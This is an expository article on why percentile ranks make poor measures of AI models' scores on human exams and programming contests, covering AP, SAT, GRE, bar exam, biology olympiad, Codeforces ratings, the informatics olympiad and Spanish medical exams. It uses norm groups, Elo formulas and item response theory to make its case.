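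The percentile range for each AP grade also changes from year to year. Daily Zhongwen's *Student Score Distributions* (2026), which reprints College Board's figures for May 2025, lists 18.8% of Biology students and 47.7% of Calculus BC students with a 5. A chart using those figures would start a 5 at the 81st percentile in Biology and the 52nd in Calculus BC. Across all subjects, according to College Board's *AP Score Distributions* (2025), the share of exams earning a 4 rose from 20.6% in 2022 to 27.4% in 2025, and the share earning a 5 rose from 15.1% to 18.0%. The lowest percentile for a 4 therefore dropped from the 64th to the 55th. Whether students improved or the grading became more generous, a model with the same grade would now outrank a smaller share of test-takers.

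### A different group in every row

Calculus BC covers more material than the other AP calculus course, Calculus AB, but College Board reports that 41.2% of BC students got a 5 in 2022, compared with 20.4% of AB students. This is probably because strong mathematics students choose BC. A middling rank among BC students may therefore require knowing more calculus than a high rank among AB students.

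For foreign-language exams, College Board also publishes results for a second norm group, the "standard" students. College Board's *Student Score Distributions* (2025) describes them as students who generally learned the language in American schools and did not report regularly speaking or hearing it, or having lived where people speak it. In 2025, 54.8% of everyone who took AP Chinese got a 5, but only 22.9% of the standard students did, according to Daily Zhongwen. The top grade starts at the 45th percentile in the whole group and the 77th in the standard one. GPT-4's table has no foreign-language exams, but a developer who wanted to add Chinese would have to choose between the two groups, and that choice would change the percentile for a 5 by 32 points.

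The biology olympiad is a more extreme case. On the 2020 semifinal of the USA Biolympiad (USABO), GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150, at the 99th percentile or above, and GPT-3.5 scored 43, at the 31st to 33rd. These percentiles are among students who had already done well in an earlier round. According to USABO's *About the Exams*, only U.S. citizens and permanent residents who place in the top 10% on the first exam may take the semifinal. In 2022, about 11,000 students took the first exam and 434, or about 4%, qualified for the semifinal, according to the Center for Excellence in Education, which runs the contest (CEE 2022).

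One can estimate how the two models would rank among all entrants. Suppose that exactly the top tenth of entrants reach the semifinal, and that everyone else would have scored lower on it than GPT-3.5 did. Then GPT-3.5 would rank at 90 + 0.1 × 31, or about the 93rd percentile, and GPT-4 at 90 + 0.1 × 99, or about the 99.9th. The gap between them would shrink from 68 percentile points to about 7. The second assumption is too strong, because some students who missed the cut would surely have beaten GPT-3.5's score of 43, so its real rank would be somewhat lower. But on the published chart, GPT-3.5's result in this contest looks worse than its 40th percentile on the LSAT, although it outscored nearly a third of a group that had to be good at biology to take part.

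### The SAT's two percentiles

College Board gives every SAT score two percentiles, which it describes in *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*. The nationally representative percentile is an estimate for all American students in the last two years of high school, including those who would not normally take the exam, and comes from a research study with weighted results. The user percentile covers students who graduated in the past three years and took the SAT.

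| Result | OpenAI's percentile | All students nationally | Actual SAT takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Reading and Writing, 710 | 93rd | 97th | 94th |
| GPT-4, Math, 700 | 89th | 95th | 91st |
| GPT-3.5, Reading and Writing, 670 | 87th | 93rd | 88th |
| GPT-3.5, Math, 590 | 70th | 79th | 73rd |

OpenAI's percentiles are close to those for actual test-takers, and the small differences probably come from its use of an older table. Comparing GPT-4 with actual test-takers was the more modest choice, because the national percentiles would have placed it higher. The national percentiles would also have shown less progress, with a gain of 16 percentile points in Math instead of 19.

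No fixed correction converts an SAT percentile among test-takers into a national percentile. At a Math score of 700, the national percentile is four points higher than the test-taker percentile, but at 500 it is three points lower (47th against 50th). SAT takers include a larger share of high scorers than the country as a whole and, in Math, a larger share of low scorers too.

The SAT and GRE rows also use different rules for ties. College Board counts everyone with an equal or lower score, while ETS (2025), which runs the GRE, counts only people with a lower score. On GRE Quantitative, the choice of rule changes the percentile by about two or three points around GPT-4's score.

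### When the group gets stronger

The GRE's norm group changes every year because ETS uses everyone who took the exam in a recent three-year period. A Quantitative score of 160 was at the 76th percentile among people who took it from 2012 to 2015, according to an ETS table in Kennesaw State University's *Verbal Reasoning and Quantitative Reasoning Interpretative Data Used on Score Reports*. The same score was at about the 61st percentile by 2023 and is now at the 50th, according to the test-preparation company Magoosh, whose page was OpenAI's source for GRE percentiles. Magoosh attributes the fall mainly to growing numbers of test-takers from India and China.

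GPT-4's GRE Quantitative score of 163 would have been at the 85th percentile in 2012–15. OpenAI put it at about the 80th, and a later table in Menlo Coaching's *GRE Percentiles* lists it at the 70th. A reader who compares the GPT-4 report's "80th percentile" with a current applicant's percentile will therefore overrate the model's mathematics. Comparing the scores themselves would be safer.

### Fewer points than a blank paper

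GPT-4's lowest percentile range was on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for high-school students in grade 10 or below. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, which OpenAI placed at the 6th to 12th percentile.

The AMC 10 has 25 multiple-choice questions. According to the contest booklet from the Mathematical Association of America, MAA's *2022 AMC 10B Problems* (2022), a correct answer earns 6 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and a question left unanswered earns 1.5. Someone who handed in a blank paper would get

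25 × 1.5 = 37.5

points, which is more than GPT-4 got. It is also more than the 36 that GPT-3.5 got, and the 36 of a GPT-4 run that could not see images. Since each question has five options, guessing at random would earn 5 correct answers on average, or exactly 30 points.

OpenAI extracted an answer letter for each question, so GPT-4 apparently left nothing blank and got 5 right. A student who knew those five answers and skipped the rest would have scored 60. The exam rewards people for skipping questions they can't answer, but OpenAI's method gave the model no chance to do that. The percentile therefore reflects both mathematical skill and a difference in how people and the model took the exam.

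GPT-4 did better on the AMC 12, which is open to students up to grade 12 according to MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025). It scored 60 points, with 10 correct answers, which put it in the 45th–66th percentile range. Without images it scored 48, with 8 correct, and fell to the 19th–40th. Luck could easily account for a two-question difference on a 25-question test, and perhaps for much of the difference between the two contests.

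The AP ranges come only from ties, but the AMC ranges are wide because they also reflect uncertainty about how hard the exam was. The 2022 score distributions were not out yet, so OpenAI used two from November 2021, for different versions of the exam, and took the lowest and highest percentiles. It warned that these figures "likely have wide uncertainty".

### Subtracting GPT-3.5 from GPT-4

The seven exams with single percentiles look best suited to measuring progress because they avoid the wide bins. The table below gives the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in percentile points and in standard deviations. The second figure is the difference between the z-scores that match the two percentiles on a normal curve. For example, on GRE Verbal, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 63rd is 0.33 above it, so the gain is 1.99 using unrounded z-scores.

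| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in percentile points | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th | 80 | 2.56 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 80th | 55 | 1.52 |
| LSAT | 40th | 88th | 48 | 1.43 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 99th | 36 | 1.99 |
| SAT Math | 70th | 89th | 19 | 0.70 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 87th | 93rd | 6 | 0.35 |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th | 0 | 0.00 |

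GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on GRE Verbal is the fourth-largest in percentile points but the second-largest in standard deviations. GPT-3.5 was already ahead of 63% of test-takers, so GPT-4 could gain at most 37 points, and it gained 36. On GRE Quantitative, GPT-3.5 ranked lower, and GPT-4's gain crossed the middle of the group, where many test-takers have similar scores.

Even Martínez, whose paper corrected the bar exam percentile, compares gains by subtracting percentiles. He calls the bar result especially startling because its gain of 80 points "far exceeded that of any other test", and lists gains of 40 points for the LSAT, 36 for GRE Verbal and 0 for GRE Writing. (From the table, the LSAT gain is 48.) The bar exam gain is more than twice the GRE Verbal gain in percentile points, but less than a third larger in standard deviations. The biology olympiad gain is larger than both by the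 same method, at least 2.8 standard deviations, although semifinalists are a selected group and a normal curve is an especially doubtful description of them.

The order in the right-hand column is not necessarily the true one. GPT-4 gained almost the same number of scaled points on both GRE sections, 16 in Quantitative and 15 in Verbal. In the 2012–15 table that Kennesaw State University reproduces, the middle 68% of test-takers span about 19 points in Quantitative and 18 in Verbal, which suggests standard deviations of about 9.5 and 9. Both gains are therefore about 1.7 standard deviations. Quantitative is well ahead if one counts people, Verbal is well ahead if one converts percentiles with a normal curve, and the two are level if one uses scaled scores.

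Part of the disagreement comes from rounding, which matters far more at the top of the curve than in the middle. A reported 99th percentile may be anything from 98.5 to 99.5, so the GRE Verbal gain could be between 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations. The same rounding at the 50th percentile would change a z-score by less than 0.03.

The gains also depend on which years' test-takers are in the comparison group. They are 58 percentile points in Quantitative and 35 in Verbal against the 2012–15 group, but about 48 and 39 against the later group in the Menlo Coaching table. The Quantitative gain therefore exceeds the Verbal gain by 23 points in the first case and about 9 in the second, although neither model's scores have changed.

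### Whose standard deviation?

A deeper reason not to rank the gains by z-score is that each standard deviation measures how much one particular group varies on one particular exam. Nearly everyone who takes the bar exam has been through law school, while people who take the GRE come from every subject. If the members of a group have similar levels of the ability an exam tests, a standard deviation covers a small range of that ability, so a modest improvement amounts to many standard deviations. Nobody knows how a standard deviation of legal knowledge among law graduates compares with a standard deviation of vocabulary and reading skill among GRE candidates, or what it would mean for them to be equal.

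Martínez ranked the same two bar exam scores, 213 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4, against several groups of test-takers. Because the scores were fixed, any difference in a model's percentile between groups comes from the group alone.

| Norm group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in percentile points | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 10th | 90th | 80 | 2.6 |
| Illinois, February | 2nd | 90th | 88 | 3.3 |
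| Illinois, July | 1st | 68th | 67 | 2.8 |
| First-timers (estimate) | 2nd | 62nd | 60 | 2.4 |

Replacing OpenAI's percentiles with those for first-time test-takers cuts GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 from 80 percentile points to 60, but hardly changes it in standard deviations. Z-scores still depend on the choice of group, and the gain looks stable because the table's figure for GPT-3.5 is imprecise. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile, whereas Martínez found that its score was at about the 2nd on the February chart. The testers' draft had said only that GPT-3.5 was "below the 10th percentile", and OpenAI may have turned that upper limit into an estimate.

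When both models are compared with the February test-takers, the gain is 3.3 standard deviations, nearly one more than among first-timers. Ranks as low as the 1st and 2nd percentiles are sensitive to rounding, so these figures are imprecise, but some of the difference is real. The February chart's median of 264 and 90th percentile of 300 suggest a standard deviation of about 28 points, compared with an estimated 35 for first-timers. The 85-point gain is therefore about 3.0 standard deviations among February test-takers and 2.4 among first-timers. The gain in points is the same whichever group is used, which is a good reason to report it first.

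### Claims the table can support

The most secure claims depend only on which model scored higher, so they don't need percentiles. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in 26 of the 34 rows, the same in seven and lower in one, the AMC 10. All seven ties are on AP exams or on GRE Writing, which has a six-point scale, so they may hide differences. Some of the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Still, such a consistent pattern across so many exams is strong evidence that GPT-4 was the better exam-taker.

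A single percentile tells us what share of a group GPT-4 outscored, provided we know which group. GPT-4 outscored about 85% of the students who took AP Biology in 2022, and about 80% of an earlier group of GRE Quantitative test-takers. Both claims assume that OpenAI marked the answers as the real examiners would have.

OpenAI concluded more broadly that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance on the majority of these professional and academic exams". If "human-level" means beating the median test-taker, the table supports this. Even at the lower end of each percentile range, GPT-4 was above the 50th percentile in 20 of the 26 rows that include percentiles. One of the 20 is the bar exam, where GPT-4 beat the median whether it is compared with February candidates, July candidates or first-timers. But the median test-taker is a biology olympiad semifinalist in one row and an ordinary university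 applicant in another, so the 20 results don't represent a single level of human ability.

The table can't show that GPT-4 was better at chemistry than at calculus, or that it improved more at law than at verbal reasoning. A fairer test of the second claim would use one group of people who had taken both the bar exam and the GRE. Each gain could then be measured in standard deviations of that group's scores on that exam, so both units would at least be based on the same people.

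## Programming contests: the 89th percentile on Codeforces and the 49th at the olympiad

Alongside exam scores, GPT-4's table included a rating of 392 on Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported in its opening lines that the company's new model, o1, "ranks in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions (Codeforces)". The same post describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for programming contests. That model ranked at the 93rd percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

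Codeforces percentiles, unlike exam percentiles, come from a rating, which is useful because ratings have more nearly equal steps than percentiles do.

### What a rating gap means

Codeforces uses an Elo-type rating, a number computed from contest results such that the gap between two ratings predicts who does better. The idea comes from chess. A contestant's rating goes up after finishing ahead of people with higher ratings and goes down after finishing behind people with lower ones. If two contestants have ratings Ra and Rb, the chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is

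1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of placing above the other. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated contestant's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%, or odds of ten to one.

The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one whether the contestants are rated 1200 and 800 or 2800 and 2400. Ratings are therefore close to an interval scale, whereas a gap of ten percentile points does not correspond to any particular odds of winning.

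The steps are equal in odds of finishing ahead, which may not mean they are equal in programming skill. Their equality in odds also depends on the formula being right. The formula implies, for example, that if A has odds of ten to one against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A has odds of a hundred to one against C. Real contestants may not fit this pattern, but one can check the prediction against contest results.

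### Twelve past contests

OpenAI's September 2024 post gave few details of its method. The company had "simulated" Codeforces contests, closely following the rules and allowing ten submissions. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave a fuller account and also reported a rating of 2724, at the 99.8th percentile, for an early version of the next model, o3.

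OpenAI tested o3 on 12 past Codeforces contests, running the model's programs on its own copy of the test environment. The contests were held between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data ended. They were for Division 1, the site's stronger contestants, though several were also open to Division 2. OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed every test. Human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest, so this rule slightly favored the model.

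Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on all the problems at once. To reduce that advantage, OpenAI gave o3, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. It then found where o3's total would have placed it in each contest, and calculated the rating that best fit those placings, given the ratings of the people around it. OpenAI checked that the same calculation recovers the known ratings of human contestants. It then compared o3's rating with Codeforces' global leaderboard of "active participants".

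The percentile therefore depends on both the entrants in the 12 contests, who determine the rating, and the people on the leaderboard, with whom that rating is compared. Most people on the leaderboard need not have entered any of the 12 contests, because the rating puts everyone on one scale. Ordinary exam percentiles don't link two groups in this way.

### Who counts as active

OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on the leaderboard or what counted as active. Codeforces users have counted active contestants in at least two ways. *Users colors stats 2010-2021* (Jarekczek, 2022) counts anyone who had entered a rated contest in the past six months. The user 123gjweq2, who published a table of percentiles in March 2024, also required at least six contests in total, so that ratings had time to settle, which left 89,352 people. The looser rule adds newcomers, who probably have lower ratings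 on average, so it would tend to raise a strong contestant's percentile.

OpenAI's figures fit the stricter count well. In 123gjweq2's table, a rating of 1900 is at the 94th percentile and 2400 is at the 99.2nd, while OpenAI put 1807 at the 93rd and 2214 at the 98th. OpenAI estimated that o3 would be among the top 200 active participants. In a group of 89,352, that is the top 0.22%, which matches the 99.8th percentile. Other developers seem to have used a similar group. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), who trained the small coding model DeepCoder-14B-Preview, put a rating of 1791 at the 92.7th percentile and 1936 at the 95.3rd.

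Under any of these definitions, the norm group is people who choose to enter programming contests, which many professional programmers never do. A commenter under a post by Qingyu said that many entrants are there to improve their job prospects. More than half of the people in 123gjweq2's count had ratings below 1200, the site's lowest band. Without this context, a reader could easily take "the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions" to mean better than 89% of programmers.

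### 450 points near the middle, 510 near the top

OpenAI published both a rating and a percentile for each system, so readers can see directly how the two scales differ. Two rows below are for o1-ioi with extra steps for choosing which programs to submit.

| System | Rating | Percentile | Gain in rating over the row above | Gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | | |
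| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 450 | 51 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 415 | 27 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | 134 | 4 |
| o1-ioi, without programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th | 285 | 3 |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98th | 122 | 2 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 510 | 1.8 |

The 450-point rating gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview spanned half of the leaderboard, while the 510-point gain from the best version of o1-ioi to o3 spanned less than 2% of it. By the rating formula, o1-preview would finish ahead of GPT-4o about 93% of the time, and o3 would finish ahead of that version of o1-ioi about 95% of the time. The first gain is 28 times as large as the second in percentile points, even though it is slightly smaller in rating points.

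Converting the percentiles to z-scores with a normal curve doesn't fix this. The first gain becomes 1.5 standard deviations and the second 0.8, so the larger gain in rating still looks smaller. The conversion fails because Codeforces ratings don't follow a normal curve. In 123gjweq2's count the mean is 1205 and the standard deviation about 378, so a rating of 3000 is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. About seven in 10,000 people on Codeforces are that high, compared with the one in a million or so that a normal curve would predict.

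Measured in actual standard deviations, the two gains are 1.2 and 1.3. Percentiles don't show the distances between scores, and those distances are rarely public. They are public here, and estimating them from a normal curve would have put the gains in the wrong order.

### The olympiad

OpenAI entered o1-ioi live in the 2024 olympiad under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile.

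The gap to explain is between o1-ioi's 98th percentile on Codeforces, where it was rated 2214, and its 49th at the olympiad. It used its full method for selecting submissions in both cases. The 93rd percentile in the September post was its Codeforces result without that method.

Much of the gap between the two percentiles must come from the comparison group. Each country sends only a few students to the olympiad. The 2026 contest had nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja recalls winning a bronze medal at the 71st percentile in 2013 and later coaching olympiad students, but isn't confident of winning any medal at the 2024 contest.

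The difference in comparison groups may not fully explain the gap between the two percentiles. Taken at face value, the results imply that the median olympiad contestant would have a Codeforces rating of about 2200, ahead of 98% of the site's active users. That could be too high, because six problems are a small sample and OpenAI's simulation may have been easier for the model than a live contest. The olympiad also gives partial credit for subtasks, which the selection method had to handle separately.

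The number of submissions had a large effect too. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs. OpenAI reported what other rules would have produced:

| Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 50, chosen at random | 156 |
| 50, chosen by the selection method | 213 |
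| 10,000, with no selection | 362.14 |

The last score, 362.14, is just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Changing the submission limit was enough to move the same model from the middle of the field to a gold-medal score. Only the 213 counts under the contest's rules, and OpenAI reported it that way. The higher score shows that the system often had correct programs among its candidates but couldn't reliably identify them.

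After the contest had ended, OpenAI gave the same six problems to o3. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal, while keeping to the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

### What contestants objected to

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a Codeforces rating of 2727, two months before it explained its method. Contestants had reasons to doubt the rating. di_z pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had verified it or knew which problems the model had solved, and proposed that OpenAI enter its models in live Codeforces contests. Commenters under a post by sberens had already asked for more openness about o1. A commenter under Qingyu's post asked why OpenAI now showed o1 at 1891 when it had reported 1673 in September. That is a large difference in rating, but the extra 218 points would have moved o1 only from the 89th percentile to about the 94th. OpenAI's February paper gave the rating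 as 1673 again.

*Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, a post on Codeforces, questioned whether a rating of 2727 meant that o3 had a fair chance of solving problems rated near 2700. People usually solve problems at their own level late in a contest, when a solution earns less than 60% of the full points. A model that solves easier problems almost instantly could collect enough points for a high rating without solving the hard ones.

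OpenAI's paper makes it possible to test this, because it lists o3's result on each of the 102 problems in the 12 contests. o3 solved 73 of them, including 8 of the 11 with difficulties between 2700 and 2900. The best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with 72% for o3.

One can also estimate a rating from these results without using speed. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating, set so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark that rates models on Codeforces problems, treats each submission as a game between the model and the problem, and finds the rating that best fits the wins and losses. The paper favours this rating over the percentage of problems solved, which ignores difficulty, and criticises the analysis of an earlier benchmark,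 CodeElo, for treating higher pass rates as a sign of better reasoning.

In the simplest version, the best-fitting rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. For 73 solved out of OpenAI's 102 problems, that rating is about 2830, with a standard error of about 70. This is higher than OpenAI's 2724, so credit for speed doesn't seem to have inflated o3's rating.

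It is more reasonable to criticize the number of attempts. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs and used a learned scoring function to choose ten of them. The paper lists how many of the 1,162 were correct, so we can use the same calculation to work out how o3 would have done with fewer attempts or without the scoring function. The percentiles below are approximate and come from the pairs that OpenAI and 123gjweq2 published.

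| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, of 102 | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at random | about 46 | about 2100 | about 96th |
| 10, at random | about 62 | about 2500 | above 99th |
| 10, chosen from 1,162 | 73 | about 2800 | 99.8th or higher |

On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but OpenAI's system submitted a correct program on its first attempt. Writing many programs and choosing well among them adds about 700 rating points in total, which gives odds of more than fifty to one against a contestant with the lower rating. The same gain is only about four percentile points, from the 96th to the 99.8th, so a reader who saw only the percentiles would probably conclude that the extra attempts hardly mattered.

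People who tried the models also noticed failures on easy problems. A commenter under a post by beaaaan was suspicious because o1, with a claimed rating of 1800, had failed the second problem of a Division 2 contest. Such failures are compatible with a high rating. On OpenAI's own list, o3 failed a problem with a difficulty of 2000 and solved one with a difficulty of 3400. The formula gives a contestant rated 2724 a 98% chance of solving the first and a 2% chance of solving the second. A few surprises are normal over 102 problems, but these two suggest that o3's strengths and weaknesses were distributed differently from those of a person with the same rating, so the rating is a poor guide to which problems it can solve.

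### After the best human

Developers have since moved from reporting percentiles in contests to claiming first place. The 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams, had 12 problems. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's report that its system solved all 12, 11 of them on the first submission, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI used an ensemble of general-purpose models, including GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. It competed live but remotely, under the organisers' guidance, and started ten minutes after the human teams.

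*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model, prepared for the August 2026 informatics olympiad, scored 535.4 points out of 600 there. It had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Two years earlier, o1-ioi had scored at the 49th percentile.

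A system's score still depends on how it uses its attempts. On the 2025 olympiad problems, a smaller Nemotron model scored 291 after its contest training. It scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3, with a procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and improves many solutions.

A score of 535.4 is at the 100th percentile of the 2026 contestants, as are scores of 499 and 600. Points still distinguish these results within one year, but they are harder to compare between years because problems vary in difficulty. The gold threshold fell by 77 points from 2025 to 2026. The larger Nemotron model scored 502 in 2025, 64 points above that year's gold threshold, and the contest version scored 174 points above the 2026 threshold. Some of that increase may reflect a better system and some a different set of problems.

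An Elo-type rating has no maximum, so unlike a percentile, it can keep rising after a system passes every human. But estimating it requires some losses. If a system solves every problem, as OpenAI's did at the World Finals, a higher rating always fits the results better, so there is no best-fitting value. *LiveCodeBench Pro* avoids infinite ratings by combining the results with a prior assumption about which ratings are likely. For a system with a perfect record, the rating depends heavily on that assumption, and only harder problems or stronger opponents can replace it with evidence.

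## Medical specialty exams: whether the same score means the same ability in a model and a person

On Codeforces, o3 solved one very hard problem but failed a much easier one, and a single rating or percentile can't show that. Ranking a model among people assumes that people and models can be ordered by a single ability, and that the questions people find hard are also hard for the model. Medical specialty exams are a good place to check these assumptions because researchers have had official scores for whole groups of doctors and, in Spain, the share of candidates who got each question right.

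### One ability, one order of difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate examinees' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the simplest one, as *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) explains, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the same curve as the Codeforces rating formula, with a question in place of the opponent. Greater ability multiplies an examinee's odds of answering correctly by the same factor on every question. If the factor is ten, even odds become ten to one in the examinee's favour, and odds of one to ten become even.

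A model can therefore be far better than people and still fit on their scale. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. That result could still fit a single scale of ability, since every question is easier for a stronger examinee. A single scale no longer fits when the order of difficulty changes, and a model does well on questions that people miss but badly on others that they get right.

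Psychometricians call the property at stake measurement invariance. A test has it if examinees with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

Test makers usually compare how equally able groups do on a question because they suspect that the test is biased, for example against non-native speakers. If the groups do differently, the question is measuring something besides the ability it is meant to test.

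Suppose half the questions on a 100-question exam ask for drug doses and half ask for a diagnosis from conflicting findings. A doctor gets 35 right in each half. A model gets all 50 doses right but only 20 of the diagnoses. Both score 70 and have the same percentile rank, but we shouldn't expect them to do equally well with a patient.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor displayed zero, no one would conclude that the robot was dead. They argue that designers calibrate a test to a particular population, so researchers must validate its scores again before treating them as measures of the same trait in a model. They want researchers to develop tests for AI instead.

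### GPT-4 among 849 Israeli doctors

In April 2024, Uriel Katz, Eran Cohen and colleagues published a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 849 resident physicians, who are doctors in specialist training. The residents had taken Israel's specialist exams in 2022, in five fields. Ynetnews' *Israeli study shows ChatGPT scores better than doctors in license exams* lists the Israel Medical Association as a partner in the study, which used the doctors' official scores. The pass mark was 65%. Stewart-Williams, in *A New Milestone for ChatGPT*, summarizes GPT-4's results:

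| Specialty | GPT-4 compared with the residents | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | Better | Passed |
| General surgery | About level | Passed |
| Internal medicine | About level | Passed |
| Paediatrics | Worse overall, but ahead of a large fraction | Passed |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | Worse overall, but ahead of a large fraction | Narrowly failed |

GPT-3.5 failed all five exams. According to *LLMs comparable performance to physicians on medical board examination*, it scored below every doctor in general surgery and in obstetrics and gynaecology. Its percentile rank in those two fields was therefore 0, the same as if it had got every question wrong.

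The official scores make clear who is in the comparison group, the question that caused most of the trouble with GPT-4's bar exam result. Even so, Healthcare Innovation's *For the First Time, GPT Outperforms Medical Students on Board Exams* (2024) misidentified the residents as medical students, who are several years behind them in training.

Even with good norms, the model and the doctors took different exams. According to Ballavenuto (2024), in *Julia Ballavenuto*, the researchers left out questions with images and translated the exam from Hebrew to English. The doctors had to interpret images to earn their official scores.

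The results also don't show that GPT-4 was better at psychiatry than paediatrics, because it was compared with a different group of residents in each exam. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it failed but still outscored a large fraction of the residents, so those residents must have failed too.

Official total scores also can't be used to test the assumption that the exam measures a single ability. GPT-4 scored about the same as the surgeons, but it could have answered different questions correctly. Checking that requires results for each question.

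### 839 questions from four Spanish exams

Spain selects doctors for specialist training through a national exam. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* describes the January 2025 exam, in which 13,711 candidates competed for 9,007 places. The exam counts for 90% of a candidate's final grade and the academic record for the other 10%. A model has no academic record, so it can be ranked by exam score but not by final grade.

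*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, October 2026) reported how newer models did on all four exams from January 2026, which had 839 valid multiple-choice questions in total. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They ran each of these six setups with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt, making 12 configurations, and each configuration answered the exams once.

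The highest scorer, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 795 questions right, or 94.8%. On the medical exam it missed one question out of 203. The lowest scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the neutral prompt, got 85.2%. Switching prompts changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, far less than it changed GPT-4's accuracy on bar questions.

The researchers mainly compared item facility, the share of examinees who answer a question correctly, between people and models. For people, they counted only candidates who answered the question, because candidates lose a point for a wrong answer and many leave blanks. For models, they used the share of the 12 configurations that answered correctly. The rank correlation between the two measures would be 1 if the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 if the orders were unrelated. The researchers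 had complete data for 828 questions.

| Exam | Questions compared | Average human facility | Average machine facility | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.40 means that questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, but only loosely. Some looseness is unavoidable because all 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly. Those 668 can't be ranked by how hard they were for the models, so nearly all the information about difficulty for models comes from the other 160.

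### What a single ability would predict

To find out whether the ceiling alone could explain the low correlation, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that were simply better than people at the same thing. The simulation works in four steps:

1. Use the share of people who got each question right as the measure of its difficulty.
2. Multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, choosing the factor so that the simulated models' average matches the real 93.2%.
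3. Draw right and wrong answers at random with those odds, allowing for the ceiling.
4. Calculate the correlation with human facility, and repeat the whole process 2,000 times.

A rough calculation from the study's published averages suggests that a model's odds of answering a question correctly would need to be about 13 times those of people. A model would then have a 76% chance of correctly answering a question that 20% of people get right, a 93% chance on one that 50% get right, and a 98% chance on one that 80% get right.

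The simulated correlation averaged 0.63 and fell between 0.59 and 0.66 in 95% of the runs. No run produced a correlation as low as the real 0.40. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for guessing, let questions differ in how well they separate strong examinees from weak ones, or changed the models' advantage.

The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that every configuration would answer correctly but fewer than half of people would. The actual number was 147. There were no questions that at least 80% of people answered correctly but fewer than half of the configurations did. The simulation also produced none, so their absence isn't evidence for either side.

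### Twelve configurations or three examinees?

The study's 12 configurations use only four models. Six use GPT-5.2, and the other six use three Claude models with two prompts each. If a model happens to lack a fact, all its configurations will probably miss the question that tests it. Machine facility therefore depends much more on chance than it would with 12 unrelated examinees, which lowers the correlation.

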